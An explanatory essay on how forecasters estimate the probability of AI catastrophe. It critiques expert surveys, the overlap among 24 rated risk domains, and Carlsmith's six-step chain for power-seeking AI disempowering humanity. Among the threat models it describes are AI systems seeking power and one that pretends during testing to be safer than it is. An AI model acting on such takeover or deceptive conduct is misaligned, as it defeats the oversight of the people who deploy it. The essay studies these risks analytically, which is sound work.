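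Worry about AI could make people more likely to respond. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered the case where concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. The share of researchers giving extinction or similar outcomes at least a 10% chance would then be about 20%, rather than the survey's roughly 40%. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Any remaining bias affects the level of the answers much more than the comparison between wordings, because people were randomly assigned a wording after they had agreed to take part.

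Grace defends the main result partly on logical grounds. Someone who gives a 5% chance to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years must give it at least 5% overall. The same goes for someone who gives 5% to the narrower loss-of-control outcome. Grace concludes that the median researcher puts the total risk at 5% or more, whichever version they saw.

This inference is valid for coherent respondents, but ESPAI gives reason to doubt that they are coherent. The loss-of-control group's median was 10%, so the same reasoning implies a median of at least 10% for any cause, but the group asked about any cause gave a median of 5%. Grace's conclusion still holds without the inference because none of the three versions had a median below 5%.

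The median would also still be 5% if some unconcerned people had quit the survey. AI Impacts considered a worst case in which the least concerned 5% of respondents left before the extinction question and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped it. The true median would then be roughly the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%. So many people chose exactly 5% that changes in the answers below it hardly affect the median, even though a small change in the answers above it was enough to double the median for loss of control.

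AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and the results might show whether the wording effect continues. Its October 2025 FAQ described them as "coming soon", but AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published them by early December 2026.

### Which headlines hold up

On the day the 2023 results came out, AI Impacts summarized them as "Median 5% or more on advanced AI leading to human extinction or similar" in a post that DailyAI reproduced. This is accurate as long as "or similar" is included and readers remember that the median is the middle respondent's answer. The mean for the any-cause version was more than three times as high.

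The press mostly dropped "or similar". According to Scientific American, the headlines were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A typical one was the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). The survey never asked for the probability of extinction alone. Because extinction is only part of "extinction or disempowerment", a coherent respondent can't give extinction a higher probability than the union. The survey's 5% is therefore an upper limit for the median on extinction, not a lower limit as "5% or greater" implies. AI Impacts acknowledges that "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability.

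"Researchers expect AI to outperform humans at everything by 2047" is accurate only for the question about tasks, and readers should see the 2116 estimate next to it. We also can't use ESPAI to calculate how much of the total risk comes from losing control of AI. Dividing the loss-of-control mean by the any-cause mean gives 19.4 / 16.2, or 120%, but a share of the total can't exceed 100%.

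## Rating a list of overlapping risks one at a time

In ESPAI, the estimate for one part of the risk was higher than the estimate for the whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by Alexander Saeri and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks ranging from toxic content to weapons. The study didn't ask about the overall risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These averages are much weaker evidence about the chance of any AI catastrophe than they seem.

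### What the experts rated

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the domains they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

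MIT FutureTech has published the wording. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was "to occur from" a given risk between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The scale defined every level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
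|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

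If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the highest level counted. A catastrophe could therefore be a million deaths, a $100 billion loss with no deaths, or the worldwide loss of privacy. Each rating is already the probability of a union over ten kinds of harm.

The five levels were meant to form a partition, but a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any of them. After a pilot, the researchers had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. Even the new threshold may be too low to exclude ordinary losses. Some experts spread the $100 billion over five years, and one wrote that AI scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, though only part of that involves AI.

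Someone who adds up losses this way might give catastrophe a probability close to 100%, because they would count it as already under way. If a tenth of a domain's raters answered 100% and the others averaged 12%, the domain's mean would be 10% × 100% + 90% × 12% = 20.8%.

The study's highest mean was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The domains with an available business-as-usual figure appear below. The figures for environmental harm, governance failure and false information (7%) come from the trade news site PPC Land. The 17% for misalignment is the 9% that remained plus the study's 8-point reduction.

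| Domain | Experts in it | Catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing its own goals) | 125 | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 155 | 14% | – |
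| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 7% |

All 24 domains stayed at 5% or more even with mitigations.

### One catastrophe, several domains

According to a footnote in the study, an AI-assisted bioweapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", yet the supplement describes the list as mutually exclusive by design. The list comes from a project that filed each of 1,725 risks from published frameworks under the most relevant heading. That works for sorting documents, but one event can still fit two headings, and two separate disasters can still happen in the same five years.

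Some domains also cause others. Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. The experts didn't all rate such causes the same way. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because other domains already covered its consequences.

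Suppose AI companies race each other, regulators fail to slow them down, and one company releases a model that helps terrorists start a pandemic. Experts could count this pandemic under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If the chance of such a pandemic is 5%, counting it under all four headings adds 20 percentage points to the sum of the ratings, while counting it under one adds 5.

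The definition of dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from AI's capabilities, whether the cause is malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. It therefore seems to include most of the possible catastrophes under weapons (21%) and misalignment (17%). If it included all of them, the probability of a catastrophe in at least one of those two domains couldn't exceed the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The probability of a catastrophe that belongs to both would then be at least 21% + 17% − 21.5% = 16.5%, so nearly every misalignment catastrophe would also be a weapons catastrophe. But a footnote in the study limits the weapons domain to people deliberately using AI. Either the experts read dangerous capabilities more narrowly than its definition suggests, or the panel's averages contradict each other. Because different people rated each domain, the averages could contradict each other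 even if every expert was coherent.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Eighteen domains at 10% or more and six at 5% or more add up to at least 210%. Using the eight figures in the table raises the minimum to about 268%. The total can exceed 100% because the outcomes overlap. It gives the expected number of domains that reach the catastrophic level, here at least about 2.7. This is not the expected number of catastrophes, because a single bioweapon attack can count in two domains.

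The probability of at least one catastrophe is still almost unconstrained. It can't be lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, and since the sum exceeds 100%, nothing in the ratings rules out a probability of 100%. If the domains were independent, the thresholds alone would put it at

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%,

and the figures in the table would raise it to about 94%.

But the domains are probably correlated, which can lower the figure a lot. With 18 independent domains at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the next five years are dangerous, with a 42% chance of catastrophe in each domain, and an 80% chance that they are calm, with a 2% chance in each. Every domain still averages 10% (20% × 42% + 80% × 2%). At least one catastrophe is almost certain in the dangerous case and has a 30% chance in the calm one,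 so the overall probability is about 44%, about half the figure for independent domains.

The range from 21.5% to 100% is easier to interpret by considering how many domains a catastrophe would involve. The chance of at least one catastrophe equals the expected number of catastrophic domains divided by the average number in futures with at least one.

| Average number of domains, if any reach catastrophe | Chance of at least one |
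|---|---|
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 12.5 | 21.5% |

The lowest figure, 21.5%, is right only if an AI catastrophe would typically fit half of the 24 headings. That is a lot, even with headings this broad, so the ratings taken at face value probably imply a figure well above 21.5%, though they don't determine how far above.

Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that the joint probability "was not assessed" and that catastrophic outcomes are likely correlated. The simplest remedy would have been to ask experts for the probability that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe by 2030. This question would have fit naturally with the existing survey item that showed all 24 domains to all 272 experts.

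A good second question would be how many of the 24 domains will reach the catastrophic level, with 100 points for each expert to divide among the possible numbers. The points on zero give the chance of no catastrophe. If the expert rated every domain, the average number implied by the points should equal the sum of their separate ratings, so the question also tests coherence. Asking about pairs of domains would have helped less. For the top two domains alone, the chance of at least one catastrophe lies between 21.5% and 42.5%, and asking for the chance of both would determine it exactly. But 24 domains make 276 pairs, and even a full set of answers would only narrow the range for the whole list, because the chance of at least one catastrophe also depends on how often three or more domains coincide.

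The existing data could still raise the lower limit. Each expert's probability of at least one catastrophe can't be below the highest figure they gave to any domain, and experts disagree about which domain is the most dangerous. Suppose one expert gives weapons 30% and power centralization 10%, and another gives the reverse. Both domains average 20%, but each expert must put the probability of at least one catastrophe at 30% or more. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could average the experts' highest ratings, though each expert's figure would cover only the domains that expert rated.

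### A forecast of the whole

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which included a kind of question the Delphi study lacked. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters give a 25% chance that it happens by the end of 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

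This gives 15.5% by 2031 for experts (62% × 25%) and 17.5% for superforecasters. Both are below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's outcome is broader. It covers AI-driven events of every kind, requires only 50 deaths instead of over a million, and allows slightly more time.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the Delphi definition is broader in other respects. It counts harms such as the loss of privacy or democracy, which needn't kill anyone or cost anything measurable. It also seems to allow losses that build up over five years, whereas LEAP's question was about an event. One person could hold both views if at least 6 of the 21.5 points came from such catastrophes.

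The Delphi figures are also means, whereas LEAP's are medians, and the two statistics were far apart in ESPAI. The 15.5% is the product of two medians, which may not equal the median forecast for 2031. The panels differ too. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that their experts are specialists in AI risk without a forecasting record, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that rating only one's own field may add to this.

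They also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support, because a forecast of 2.2% would also be within an order of magnitude of 21.5%. Differences in the severity of the outcome matter more than this wide margin. LEAP's experts gave only a 0.3% chance to an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), but that catastrophe would have to kill over 10% of people.

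### How news reports described it

The universities' announcements treated the overlap differently. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 24 probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) does give a single figure, saying that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. "At least" makes this correct, but "at least 21.5%" would also have been correct and more informative.

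Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, says in both releases that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at this level as intolerable. The comparison is fair for any single domain, provided the ratings are roughly right and the catastrophes are comparable. But the number of domains above 10% depends on how the researchers divided the list. If they had split the weapons and cyberattacks domain into four non-overlapping domains of about 5% each, "18 of 24" would have become "17 of 27" without any change in what the experts believed.

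News coverage mostly repeated the count. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opens with a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe and reports the 18 domains without mentioning that they overlap. PPC Land, however, explains that an AI-made biological agent would fall under two headings.

The clearest misreading is in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), whose headline continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". This could be based on either of two figures in the study, the 21.5% mean probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities or the 21.6% of experts who chose dangerous capabilities as one of their top three concerns. Neither is the share of experts who think AI could develop such capabilities. Even an expert who gives catastrophe a 5% chance presumably thinks it could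 happen. The article's summary also reports a 20% chance that AI does something catastrophic, which presents a figure for one domain as a figure for all of them.

The *AI Priority Risk View* on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website misleadingly describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". Each expert actually had 100 points to divide among the levels, so a bar of 20% could mean that every expert put 20 points on catastrophe, or that a fifth of them put all 100 there.

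### Whether the ranking survives

The researchers' main defense is that they wanted to rank the risks. Organizations have limited resources and need to know which risks to address first, and ranking 24 specific dangers takes technical knowledge that general forecasters lack. Slattery told Burnham that the study doesn't claim these catastrophes will definitely happen, only that experts think they are "worth paying attention to now". A ranking doesn't require the probability that at least one of the catastrophes happens, and the order can still be right if all the experts overestimate the probabilities to a similar degree.

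The ranking has weaknesses too. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that it uses average severity, weighted by probability, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, the same as one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. Yet in financial terms, the first costs at most $100 million and the second at least $50 billion on average. The top five domains all score between 3.44 and 3.49, even though their chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. Score differences that small could easily be due to chance or to who rated which domain.

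Overlap distorts the ranking by favoring broad domains. "Dangerous capabilities" can include a cyberattack, a bioweapon or an AI system copying itself, so experts have more reasons to rate it highly than they have for a narrow domain. When harm in one domain leads to harm in another, the first domain's rank depends on whether experts count the later harm.

More seriously, a correct ranking of separate risks can be a bad guide to which combination to tackle. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe involving both dangerous capabilities and weapons, the two highest-rated risks, is 15%, while the probability of one involving both dangerous capabilities and power centralization is only 5%. Preventing every catastrophe in the top two domains would reduce the total risk by 21.5 + 21 − 15 = 27.5 percentage points. Preventing those in dangerous capabilities and power centralization would reduce it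 by 21.5 + 18 − 5 = 34.5 points. Power centralization should then be the second priority, despite its lower rating, because work on dangerous capabilities would already have dealt with most of the weapons risk. Choosing the best combination requires estimates of the overlaps, which the survey didn't ask for.

Asking experts to choose their top three concerns avoids one of these problems, since everyone saw the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Three of the five most chosen domains were also among the five most severe. But overlap can distort this ranking in the opposite direction, by splitting votes among similar risks. Someone worried about AI's effect on the truth had to spread their choices over false information, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. About 22% of experts chose each of the last two, and a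 single heading for all three might have come first.

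## Multiplying a chain of conditional steps

The Delphi panel rated its 24 risks without estimating how often one leads to another. A forecaster can instead write one route to catastrophe as a series of steps and estimate the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. By the product rule, multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole route.

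Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems with faulty objectives permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems because they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

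### Six premises and their product

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
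| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of these figures. At step 2, the 20% chance of weak incentives mainly covers the possibility that collections of specialized systems can do the work without APS systems. Carlsmith gives step 3 only 40%, partly because ordinary testing should expose many problems before deployment, though a system might pretend to be safer than it is. At step 5, Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is much less harm than disempowering everyone.

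The product is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of the steps, particularly the lowest ones. Adding ten points to a step raises the product by a quarter if the step was at 40%, but by only an eighth if it was at 80%.

| Step changed by ten points | Product if lower | Product if higher |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 or step 4 (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Step 2 (80%) | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Step 3 or step 5 (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
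| Step 6 (95%, raised only to 100%) | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| All six | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Someone who is ten percentage points more pessimistic than Carlsmith at every step estimates about eight times the risk that someone ten points more optimistic does. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

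In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to above 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. Step 5 is a likely source of the increase, because Carlsmith had told a reviewer that a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than the original figure allowed. If only step 5 changed, it would have to rise from 40% to 78% to bring the product to 10%.

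### A lower bound that depends on the number of steps

Carlsmith warned that the product is a lower bound, since AI systems could take power even if one or more of the six premises were false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI.

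The number of steps can also affect the answer. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If so, each added step lowers the product, even if that step is almost certain. Suppose a forecaster adds five steps to Carlsmith's chain, each of which should get 99%. The product should fall only from 5.1% to 4.9%, but if the forecaster cautiously enters 90% for each, it falls to 3.0%. This tendency to avoid extreme probabilities makes the total too small when every step must hold, whereas it inflates the total when a survey lists scenarios as alternatives.

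To test for this, Carlsmith wrote a shorter chain with three steps: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering humans (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from the six-premise chain. The two estimates are strictly inconsistent, because the shorter chain drops the requirement of strong incentives and so describes a broader outcome, which must be at least as likely. Raising the last step from 20% to about 23% would fix this trivial error. The agreement isn't strong evidence, though, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep the versions consistent.

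### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that nobody should use this style of reasoning. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied these to get about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky replied, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination.

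Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People don't fully suppose that the earlier steps have happened, they overlook other ways to reach the outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. The first is the hardest to avoid, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing any stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Before the race, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second rises to 82%. With each further pass, the chance rises to 89% for the third stage and about 90% for each of the rest. The chance of passing all six is therefore 27%, compared with 1.6% if every stage is left at 50%. After four passes, the chance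 of passing both remaining stages is 81%, close to the market estimate. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the argument, Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable, and the more likely mistake was leaving the last stages at 50% even supposing Trump had passed the earlier ones.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, a chain of n steps gives a result near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

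Soares's own answers show the effect. Soares gave the steps of the three-step chain 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and those of the six-step chain 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The longer chain describes a narrower outcome, so its lower total isn't necessarily inconsistent. But Soares gave strong incentives a probability of 100%, so assuming them shouldn't change the later probabilities. The probability that safe systems are difficult to build should therefore have been the same in both chains, but it fell from 95% to 90%.

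Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, assigned probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. The similarity to Carlsmith's result could mean that two informed people agree about the risk, or that moderate answers to the same six questions give similar products.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a related model in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that, for someone with no reason to favor one possibility over another, the relationships between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears.

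### A chain for survival

Carlsmith also restated the argument in positive terms, as six ways to avoid catastrophe, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. This version was meant to counter the effect of wording, but it can't reveal a bias from the number of steps. Any one of the six ways is enough to avoid catastrophe, so moderate answers at each step lower the estimated chance of catastrophe in both versions.

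Soares suggested comparing the chain for catastrophe with one for survival, in which several things must go right. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Soares imagined someone giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, but did not endorse the figures.

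| Chain | Product | What it implies if read as a full estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps to catastrophe | 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 5.1% | 94.9% chance of avoiding it |
| Three steps to survival | 50% × 75% × 60% = 22.5% | 77.5% chance of catastrophe |

The same person could find every figure in both chains sensible, yet the two products add up to only 27.6%. They should add up to 100%, because humanity must either suffer the catastrophe or avoid it.

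The contradiction comes from reading both products as full estimates. Carlsmith's steps together amount to a catastrophe, but a catastrophe could also happen in other ways, so 5.1% is a minimum for the probability of catastrophe. Soares's steps are supposed to be necessary for survival, so 22.5% is a maximum for the probability of survival. Carlsmith replied that not all of them are necessary, since humanity might, for example, survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

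The overall chance of survival therefore depends mainly on how likely humanity is to survive when at least one of Soares's conditions fails, a probability that neither chain includes. Even if survival is certain when all three hold, an overall chance of 95% requires survival in (95 − 22.5) / 77.5 ≈ 94% of the other cases. Under the same assumption, someone who thinks the chance in those cases is 50% should put the overall chance at about 61%.

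In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland raises a similar concern. He thinks asking how humanity might avoid catastrophe could produce lower risk estimates than asking how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

### The case for splitting anyway

Asking for the total probability directly doesn't remove these errors. Carlsmith points out that a single question can hide how many things have to happen, and some outcomes do require many. His example, in reply to Soares, was winning the lottery and then getting struck by lightning during a shark attack on the following New Year's Day. Anyone who judged that story as a whole could easily overestimate its probability, as the forecasters in Istanbul did when adding a Soviet invasion of Poland to the scenario made a diplomatic break seem more likely.

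Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method after Yudkowsky used Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, freezing people for later revival, as an especially bad example. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and saw only one plausible route to revival. He admits that an early version had so many categories for "other" failures that they alone gave a 75% chance of failing. But businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares that pass each stage, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share. However, nobody can measure the steps to an AI catastrophe the way businesses can measure those stages.

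Soares wanted forecasters to make more use of alternative routes, but *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a long list of ways for something to happen can make it look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the forecaster should have given each route 2% instead, the correct figure is 18%.

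When steps share a cause, a better remedy is to make that cause a step of its own. In the nomination example, a forecaster could first ask whether Trump is a strong campaigner, then estimate his chance of winning in each case. Carlsmith favors this approach but doubts that every pair of steps shares a cause. For instance, the difficulty of the technical problem seems to have little to do with how well society responds to it.

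### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve reviewers gave Carlsmith their own estimates, with totals from 0.00002% to over 77%. Superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment later answered the same questions, in a project Open Philanthropy supported with a $231,000 contract. Carlsmith (2023) reports their final medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The products below are the step estimates multiplied together, and the last column shows each person's or group's overall estimate.

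| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
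| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiple stages, put his overall probability 21 percentage points above the product of his probabilities for the individual steps. Most of the others seem to have simply used the product.

Although the superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians, their first round suggests that the chain did not bias them toward low numbers. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters worked alone, and their medians for the steps multiply to 0.9%, above their median overall estimate of 0.3%. A different person can supply the median at each step, so neither gap shows that anyone's chain conflicted with their own total.

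In 12 of the 21 individual forecasts, the overall figure matches the product of the steps, allowing for rounding. These forecasters probably multiplied, so their totals aren't an independent check on the chain. Two others gave 5% and 15% overall, although their steps multiply to 0.007% and 0.4%. Both overall figures match the forecaster's answer for step 5, so these two may have answered the overall question as if the earlier steps had already happened. Good Judgment asked everyone whether a direct estimate would have differed from the product, but people who have just estimated six steps can hardly answer without being influenced by them.

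The chain is more useful for finding where forecasters disagree. The superforecasters' medians for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. The superforecasters were more confident that people will build dangerous systems, and far more confident that those systems won't end up in charge. Part of the gap in the last three steps is about values, since the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers whether it would be one largely a philosophical question, and hasn't moved far toward the superforecasters' overall estimate.

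The total is also low partly because of the deadline. In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. They gave a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2070. Together these estimates imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, compared with their 1% by 2070.

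### Sampling the steps in "Dissolving AI Risk"

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) adapted Carlsmith's chain for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. Respondents were asked to assume that someone builds AGI, with no deadline. One step in the chain now distinguished loss of control from deliberate misuse. Bates also asked directly for the probability that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe.

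| Group | Direct estimate | Product of average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| Self-described experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

Bates considers this good agreement. The direct estimates are higher, as the multiple-stage objection predicts, but they should be at least somewhat higher anyway, because the direct question also covers routes outside the chain.

The essay's headline figure is only 1.6%. To get it, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study why we see no sign of aliens. Bates drew an answer for each step from the spread of survey answers, multiplied them into one synthetic forecast, repeated this many times, and summarized the forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds. A chain gives a low result if even one step is low, so low results were common. About a third of the synthetic forecasts were below 1%, and only 7.6%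 were above 35%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The choice of average matters even with two steps. Suppose half the respondents give each step 5% and the other half give it 50%. Pairing every answer to the first step with every answer to the second, then multiplying, produces four equally common forecasts: 0.25%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 25%. Their plain average is 7.6%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of only 2.7%. This pairing can also create forecasts that nobody gave, since the same people may have given 5% to both steps.

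Critics objected that if the synthetic forecasts stand for worlds we might live in, the law of total probability requires a plain average. If, as in Bates's distribution, there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. The plain average of the synthetic forecasts is 9.65%.

Bates defended the geometric mean as a reasonable summary but cared more about the distribution, and compared the situation to owning a house that might have faulty wiring. Suppose a bad electrician wired 18% of the houses in a neighborhood, and those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the rest have a 1% chance. The average risk is about 10%, but no house has that risk, so an owner would benefit from finding out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for investigating whether AI risk is high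 or low, but not for using the lower figure that the geometric mean gives. In the example, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a 2.3% risk of fire, and an insurer who based premiums on it would lose money.

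## Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A single chain of steps, like Carlsmith's, covers only one route to catastrophe. Engineers who study accidents usually have to combine many routes, some of which share causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors as the first large application of fault trees and event trees to this problem. Researchers have since applied both methods, along with Bayesian networks, to AI.

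| Tool | Direction | What experts supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Back from the catastrophe to its causes | The causes, how they combine, and a probability for each basic cause | The probability of the catastrophe, and the smallest sets of causes that produce it |
| Event tree | Forward from an initiating event | The forks that follow, and a probability for each branch given the earlier ones | The probability of every end state |
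| Bayesian network | Along arrows from causes to effects | The variables, the arrows, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable | The probability of any combination of outcomes, before or after new evidence |

### Two routes that share a cause

Fault trees combine causes through gates. An AND gate requires all the events below it, while an OR gate requires at least one. Suppose the catastrophe at the top of the tree is that someone uses a stolen AI model to kill over 10% of people by 2100. They could do it with a cyberattack or a pathogen, so an OR gate joins the two routes. Each route has an AND gate, because someone has to steal the model and the attack has to succeed.

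Say the theft has a 10% chance. If it happens, the cyberattack has a 40% chance of killing on this scale and the pathogen has a 50% chance, and neither affects the other's chances. These figures are deliberately high to keep the arithmetic simple. The cyberattack route has a probability of 10% × 40% = 4%, and the pathogen route has a probability of 10% × 50% = 5%.

Both routes begin with the same theft, so the correct method is to count it once and combine only the attacks:

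10% × (1 − 60% × 50%) = 7%.

Treating the two routes as independent gives 1 − 96% × 95% = 8.8%, which is about a quarter too high because it in effect allows for two separate thefts, either of which could lead to disaster.

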